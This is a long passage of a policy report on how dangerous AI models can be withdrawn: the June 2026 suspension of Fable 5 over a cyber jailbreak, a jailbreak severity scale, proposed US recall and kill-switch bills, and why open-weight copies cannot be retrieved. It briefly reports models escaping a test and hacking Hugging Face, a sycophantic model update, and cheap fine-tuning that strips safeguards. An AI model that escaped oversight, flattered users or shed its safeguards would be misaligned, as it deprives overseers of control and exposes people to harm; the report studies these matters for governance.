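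The order was also poorly matched to the hazard. It would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian engineer who was fixing her own company's code. It became a general withdrawal only because Anthropic could not tell such users apart. Other models that could produce the reported results remained on sale.

A more proportionate response would have been to block requests to find vulnerabilities, or send them to a weaker model, while both sides examined the evidence. Accounts differ on whether the government offered that choice. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed it or paused access. Anthropic's source described a demand to take both models down. If Sacks is right, the company could have avoided the shutdown with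 a temporary filter that would have disrupted its users far less.

Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so verification was better than in many vehicle recalls. But Anthropic's announcement gives CAISI's conclusion in one sentence, without the results.

Anthropic had no effective appeal. Unlike a car maker facing a recall order, it had no formal chance to respond first, only a few hours of phone calls. The Next Web (2026) reports that on 23 June the legal technology company Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the government and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion had a serious argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering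 a prompt amounts to exporting the model. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped its case after access returned, so no court settled the question.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included detecting security risks and informing the government of malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

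### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

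Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results.

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different kinds of attack does the same technique work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

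If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak revealed a single devastating flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so a jailbreak that helped someone find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero.

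Counting only what a model adds beyond a baseline is a sensible way to avoid alarm over information anyone can get. But as competing models improve, the baseline rises, and a dangerous ability that every developer fails to control eventually counts as no gain. Each company could then defend its weak safeguards by pointing to the others. American regulators required recalls of Takata's airbags even though many car makers had installed them. An AI regulator would need a separate way to deal with hazards that many models share.

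If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score CJS-0, and the company most affected by the order helped write a scale that classes what triggered it as harmless. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework and want other developers to join it. They also warn that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish how long each took to fix the problem.

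Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other developers whose models are affected. Participants in its programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks, however, may not disclose even a fixed jailbreak outside the programme without consent, which could leave other companies unaware that their models have the same weakness.

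### Customers who built on the model

Legion told the court that it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is an American company but employs Canadian software developers in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

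Legion's description calls for some scepticism, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion responded that AI competition moves so fast that a company cannot regain ground lost during a suspension. Either way, withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably do much more damage.

Replacing a model involves more than changing its name in the software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool and automated process that called the suspended models, directly or indirectly. Some software is set to use whichever model is newest, so its owner may not know which version it uses. A substitute may also need new tests and a new check against promises to customers or sector rules. A bank that has spent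 two months testing one model for reviewing loans, for example, cannot safely switch to another the same day.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer for Anthropic to re-enable access. Greenberg Traurig warned customers to check that their suppliers were not still sending requests to a suspended model. A regulator would have to check cloud platforms and suppliers too before it could call a withdrawal complete.

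Ordinary contracts handled the suspension poorly. Spencer Fane observed that 18 days was longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but perhaps too short to justify ending a contract. The firm recommended clauses on notice, reduced fees and help with moving to another model. It also asked whether a correction that makes a model refuse more requests counts as a material change to the service. A customer that pays for debugging help might reasonably consider the June classifier a material change.

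O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers write the right to make such corrections into their contracts and agree fallbacks with safety-critical customers. The fallback might be an earlier model, conventional software or a person. It has to work when the model is withdrawn, so the customer would need to test it regularly and keep enough trained staff. O'Brien and colleagues also cautioned that some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, might not be safe enough even with a fallback. It may be better not to rely on the model for these uses.

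### Work that outlasts the model

When a developer disables a model, its earlier outputs remain. Code it wrote keeps running in other companies' products, and an attacker keeps any exploit it supplied. OpenAI's rollback changed ChatGPT's later replies but could not undo any decisions users had made on the sycophantic version's advice.

For some faults, the developer would also have to trace what the model had already produced. If a model had been inserting the same security flaw into software, switching it off would stop new cases, but customers who had received the code would still need a warning. A developer with good records could find the affected customers and write to each one, much as a car maker writes to registered owners.

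A developer can search only as far back as its records go. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy hurt its relationships with customers. If Anthropic discovered a fault six weeks after launch, the records from the first days would already be gone. Keeping records longer would help to find the people affected, but it would also expose more private conversations to theft.

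## Who can order a model withdrawn in the United States

The Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because Congress had never given anyone the power to withdraw a dangerous AI model, and by early December it still had not. Members of Congress have proposed at least four bills that would create that power, but they disagree about who should hold it. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, but those laws rely on published plans, incident reports and fines.

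### What a recall power must specify

A law that lets officials withdraw a model has to settle seven points.

1. Who decides? A technical agency can judge the evidence better, but a cabinet secretary can usually act faster and answers directly to the president.
2. On what evidence? Officials might need only a credible report, or they might have to repeat the test themselves.
3. How serious and how close must the danger be? The FAA can ground an aircraft before an accident, as long as the fault is likely to exist in others of the same design.
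4. Which lesser measures come first? Blocking one type of request may be enough.
5. How long does the order last? Without an expiry date, officials can keep an emergency order in force simply by doing nothing.
6. How can the developer appeal? NHTSA must hear a car maker before it orders a recall, which would take too long if an AI model were attacking hospital computers that day.
7. When does the order end? The developer needs to know what it has to fix.

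Officials can reasonably order a model withdrawn on thin evidence if the order expires within days and a judge can review it soon. An order with no end date needs much stronger evidence.

### Export controls and federal testing

Export controls govern who may receive sensitive goods, software and technical information. They can take effect within hours, but officials base decisions mainly on where a technology is going and who will receive it, not on whether it is safe to use. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, the June order restricted only foreign nationals, regardless of how they used the model.

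LawAI, a legal research institute, took no position on whether the June order was wise, but called it a heavy-handed response that relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. It urged Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made a few companies delete AI models. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete models it had trained on users' photos, after the commission accused it of misleading those users. Such settlements follow long investigations of deceptive conduct, so they would be of little use in an emergency.

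CAISI, the government's own AI testing office, is also part of the Commerce Department. It is within the department's standards institute, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*. CAISI evaluates frontier models and also their safeguards, as it did in June, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

An executive order at the start of June 2026 gave the government a better chance to find dangers early. It asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies could decline, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). If testers found something alarming, officials would have to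 persuade the developer to wait or find another law to use. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used another law in the case of Fable 5.

Making the tests compulsory would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The institute thought that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

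The White House has continued to prefer agreements. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not binding, but on 3 December officials and company leaders set its first deadlines (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The officials and company leaders also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

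An auditor may well notice a danger before officials do, but under a voluntary accord the company can overrule the auditor and keep the model running. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore argues that the government must always keep the authority to act when private auditing fails.

### State laws rely on reports and fines

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them and finds that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

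California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025), up to a maximum of $1 million per violation.

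New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

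None of the three laws appears to let a state official order a model withdrawn. California has some indirect influence because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer had promised to withdraw a model that passed a certain danger threshold and then kept selling it, the state could seek a fine. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share of revenue for the largest developers.

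In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Four bills in Congress

None of the four federal proposals was law as of December 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | When they can act | What they can order |
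|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An AI system could cause catastrophic harm, for example after a loss of control | Anything from slowing the model down to shutting it down |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, and when a model is dangerous | Refuse approval or block the model |
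| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Before release, or when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Block release or halt the model |

Their prospects are uncertain. Committees in the House of Representatives approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

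### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for withdrawing a model is Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the bill from a longer draft law and introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The Secretary of Commerce could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

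The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any correction that would remove the danger. The June letter to Anthropic included almost none of this information.

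Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, here until mid-July, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

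At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate, but the Secretary could also appoint the person who ran the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on the claim that the law was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its model for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, and a judge might never look at it if the Secretary let the provisional order expire. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act it could have begun and ended without ordinary court review.

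The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., but the model would stay offline unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge would mainly consider whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is an easier test for the government to pass than whether the order was correct.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, but not provisional ones. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

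An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer violate it, which would probably include a cloud company that kept running the model for the developer. By contrast, the European Commission's recall power under Article 93 of the AI Act applies only to the provider.

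### Weak points in the FRONTIER Act

Under the evidence rules, the Secretary would need a technical assessment for a final order only if the department had already published methods for making one. This would give a Secretary who wanted to avoid the requirement a reason not to publish any. The Secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice.

The threshold of more than 50 casualties in one incident would exclude many harms that lead to recalls of other products. GM's faulty ignition switch, for example, killed people in separate crashes. A chatbot that gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine might never meet the threshold. A narrow threshold makes sense for a power to act within hours, but widespread harm to individuals then needs a slower procedure, which section 8 does not provide.

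The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so models below that threshold could become dangerous. The bill would let the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

Anthropic's main defence in June was that other AI models could find the same software flaws. That argument might not work under the FRONTIER Act, which excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". The bill would therefore cover hazards that many models share, which Anthropic's severity scale can miss. But its wording is not entirely consistent. The section on weapons refers only to help that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a rival's chatbot is publicly available.

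Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is meant to prevent improvised orders like the one in June. But an official could use export controls again by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

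### What the revised text changed

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would have replaced these three enacted laws with a federal system that did not yet exist.

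Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on private verification organisations to assess them. But Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the change that made it more attractive to the states may have lost it Republican support. The time limits and court procedures above come from the July text and could change again.

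### Kill switches, licences and resident evaluators

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The details are in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

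Under Lieu's proposal, Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model's abilities, restrict access, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. It would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The proposal handles lesser measures better than the FRONTIER Act, which allows partial restrictions but does not require the Secretary to try them first. However, Lieu's announcement mentions no time limit, hearing or appeal.

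The bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The federal cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules on coverage, Roll Call reported. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could find out what happened.

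Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, much as an aircraft design needs a type certificate. Private verification organisations would help assess the models. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, which suggests that the supposedly voluntary reviews already work a little like approval. Licensing changes who suffers from delay, because a model stays off the market if the evidence is unclear before release, but usually stays on the market while officials investigate after release.

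The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce would have the authority to block the release of any that were unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require limits on how quickly a developer increased its models' abilities, which would give it real power over developers for the first time.

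The legislation's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November and promised both emergency powers and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model without the evaluators and standards meant to inform the decision.

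### Speed against error and misuse

An AI agent can attack many computers in the time a car regulator takes to open an investigation. A developer may also hesitate to withdraw a profitable model. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act add that no law guarantees a company can shut down its own system. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake.

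Officials might act on weak evidence when the possible damage is large, but they risk imposing costs that far exceed the expected benefit. Suppose that suspending a model for a week costs its users $200 million, and that the model could cause a disaster that does $20 billion of damage. The suspension is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $2 million, a hundredth of the cost. Officials can rarely tell from a single jailbreak report which of these situations they are in.

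Mistaken orders could also discourage reporting, since a developer's partners and staff may hesitate to report a problem if any report might take a model offline. This is a good reason to separate reporting from punishment, as aviation does, and to have CAISI repeat the test before officials act, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

Political misuse is a realistic concern. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Schiff called the attempt to "kill the company" a "hostile, dictatorial kind of an act", according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*. But his MONITOR Act would let officials in the same administration decide whether Anthropic could release its next model. Published reasons and court review would make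 it harder to use such a power to punish a company, but they would help little if the review came six weeks too late.

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could weaken American companies against foreign competitors. This objection is stronger against licensing every model than against an emergency power to withdraw one, which officials would seldom use. Such a power could also influence companies without officials issuing an order, as the power to order recalls does in the car industry.

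Customers have the least protection. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to consider how an order would affect a hospital or power company that relies on the model. The section allows an order to exempt particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could let a hospital keep using the model under supervision. Congress could require officials to consider such exemptions in every order. It could also limit the first order to about a week unless a judge extended it, which would still let officials act the same day.

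## Copies of a model that cannot be retrieved

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back its faulty GPT-4o update in about a day. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. A recall order could prevent accidents by stopping the main suppliers from offering such a model and making many businesses give it up, but it would do little about people who want the model because it is dangerous.

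### How copies leave the developer's control

Open release is the most obvious way for copies of a model to become impossible to retrieve. An order could require the publisher to take down its download page, hubs such as Hugging Face to delete their copies, and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but files on people's own disks would remain. The European Commission's power to recall general-purpose models applies only to the provider, so the Commission could not use it to order hubs to delete their copies.

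In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very widely used image generator, without giving a reason. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working. But other people had copies that the licence let them share, so the model was soon back on the same platform under another account. An official recall would have covered the new page too, though not the private copies it came from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the big platforms significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

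Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. Meta sent takedown notices, but there was no central server to shut down, and copies kept circulating. A developer has a stronger legal position after a leak than after an open release, because the people holding the weights have no licence to use them. Reputable hubs and cloud companies will usually cooperate with requests to remove the weights, but foreign intelligence services and criminals who keep the file private won't.

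A developer that licenses its model knows its customers, so a recall order could reach all of them, and the contract can require them to delete the weights. But the developer would have to take each customer's word that no backup remained, and a single employee can make a licensed copy public. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

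People also change the copies they hold, either by fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own data) or by merging it with another model (combining their weights). Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. An order can legally cover these modified versions, as the FRONTIER Act would, but a hub that searches for the original name or file will miss many of them.

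Copies of datasets have stayed in circulation after their publishers withdrew them. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video of students. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found that both remained available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets with other names. Researchers kept using them in hundreds of papers.

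A developer can make a successor that contains none of the original's weights by training a smaller model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. They took their public demonstration offline within days, partly because some of Alpaca's answers were false, but left the training data and code available. In a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, the two Republican chairmen wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs on a large scale.

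A regulator could order the original developer to close the accounts used to distill its model, but the new model would keep what it had already learned. The regulator would also have to test whether the new model had the same fault, because a distilled model may learn a dangerous skill without the original's refusals, or learn neither.

### Why recalls prevent accidents better than misuse

Suppose people are running 100,000 copies of an open-weight model, and a fault in it causes 500 accidents a year, such as deleted files or wrong doses of medicine. A regulator traces the holders of 60% of the copies, and 70% of those holders correct or replace the model.

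0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The recall corrects 42,000 copies, or 42% of the total. This completion rate is lower than the 62% that major car makers reach in the United States, but if every copy is equally risky and the correction works, it would still cut accidents from 500 a year to 290.

The risk is unlikely to be the same for every copy. A company's customer service system may answer more questions in an hour than a hobbyist's copy does in a year. If the corrected 42% of copies handled 90% of use, accidents would fall by about 90%. Accidents could also fall by less than 42%, because the copies that nobody maintains may be both the hardest to trace and the most dangerous, like old cars with Takata airbags.

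Suppose that 20 of the holders want the model for cyberattacks. They will ignore the notice, and if they lost their copies, they could get new ones. Even a recall that removed 99% of the copies would leave 1,000, and anyone could duplicate one of those as often as they liked. If only ten copies existed and each had an independent 42% chance of disappearing, the chance that all ten would disappear would be about 1 in 5,900.

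Removing a model from the main hubs might still reduce misuse a little. Some attackers would give up, but they would probably be the least determined and skilled, so harm would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of attackers.

Ordinary users and businesses behave differently because they gain nothing from keeping a faulty model. A company that kept using one after a public warning would risk lawsuits and angry customers. Many people download whatever version a hub or program offers by default, so replacing that version protects them even if they never read the notice. These are good reasons to issue notices for open-weight models even though some copies will survive.

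### Businesses that have built on a model

A company can respond to a notice only if it knows the notice concerns it. The House chairmen examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, three American companies that used Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's servers, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

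Bot Mutiny adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had contracted with or paid the Chinese companies behind these models. If Alibaba had needed to recall a Qwen model, it could not have found Airbnb on a list of paying customers. An American regulator could send an order to Airbnb or its server provider, but only after learning that Airbnb used the model. The committees investigated for seven months, using three companies as case studies. The chairmen pointed out that a model can also end up in other products under a new name, so some businesses may not know what they are running.

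Replacing a model also takes time. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They based those figures on the history of Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a House committee had called a threat in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

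The comparison is imperfect because replacing software does not involve physical work on masts. In their foreword, the chairmen make a more cautious claim about AI, that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work". A company that knows which models it runs and has an alternative might well manage in months. Finding and replacing every renamed copy across an economy could take years, but the report's evidence for that is an analogy. Either way, a recall order for a widely used open-weight model would need different deadlines for different uses, and the most dangerous uses would have to stop at once.

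### Releasing a model in stages

A developer cannot reverse an open release, so its last good opportunity to correct the model comes before release. In a staged release, the developer first lets a few outside testers use the model, then offers it as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The developer can still withdraw the model at any point before it publishes the weights.

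Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the developer cannot take the weights back, so the framework relies on the wider ecosystem to respond.

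The framework's main example is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights last. Yet *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement should be treated with some caution, as should Z.ai's account of its own release. But the American government's testers at CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. Staging a release gives a developer time to find problems, but the developer still has to be willing to delay or change the release because of them.

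A government might want to decide for itself whether to restrict a model's open release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American public bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between releasing a model and withholding it. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model without the developer's help and the developer could still recall it. However, every answer would require communication between the user's computer and the server, which would slow the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Developers could also lock a model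 to particular chips, but this requires specialised hardware that many users lack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. During training, Moonshot had already reduced the model's ability to attack software.

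Moonshot had noticed that this ability grew as the company extended the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives other models' scores on the same test.

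| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous open-weight version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But training without them would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model was still far better at attacking software than its predecessor. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

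The test also doesn't show how much time and money someone with the weights would need to train the model on security material again and get from 81% back to 90.5%. If a weekend and a few hundred dollars are enough, the cuts protect mainly against casual users.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The table offers some support, since an attacker who wanted an open-weight model could already get a slightly better one from DeepSeek. But Moonshot's limit rises with the frontier, so it doesn't cap how dangerous a released model can be. If closed models become much better at attacking power grids, the rule would let Moonshot publish similar abilities a few months later.

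Removing dangerous material from training data may work better in biology, where dangerous tasks require specialised knowledge that few ordinary tasks do. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which developers filtered out such material before the main training, and this made it harder to teach the models that material later. In one experiment the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Results vary, and an attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt.

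### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Other researchers try to build safeguards that survive retraining. They measure success by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, where each step adjusts the weights slightly. Developers often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards withstand only several hundred when other teams attack them. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars on some models. For GLM-5.3, a much larger model, the House chairmen put the price of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

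Only one attacker has to pay this cost. If one person spends $5,000 removing a model's safeguards and posts the result, and 1,000 others download it, the cost is $5 per download. Tse and colleagues make the same point about skill, since an ordinary user can run a version that a professional team has modified. A safeguard that takes a day to remove may therefore delay misuse by little more than a day.

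These methods are more useful against accidents. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its customer letters, for example, the model may refuse fewer dangerous requests. A safeguard that survived a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could prevent some of these mistakes, even if it barely slowed an attacker.

### Licences, tracing and takedowns

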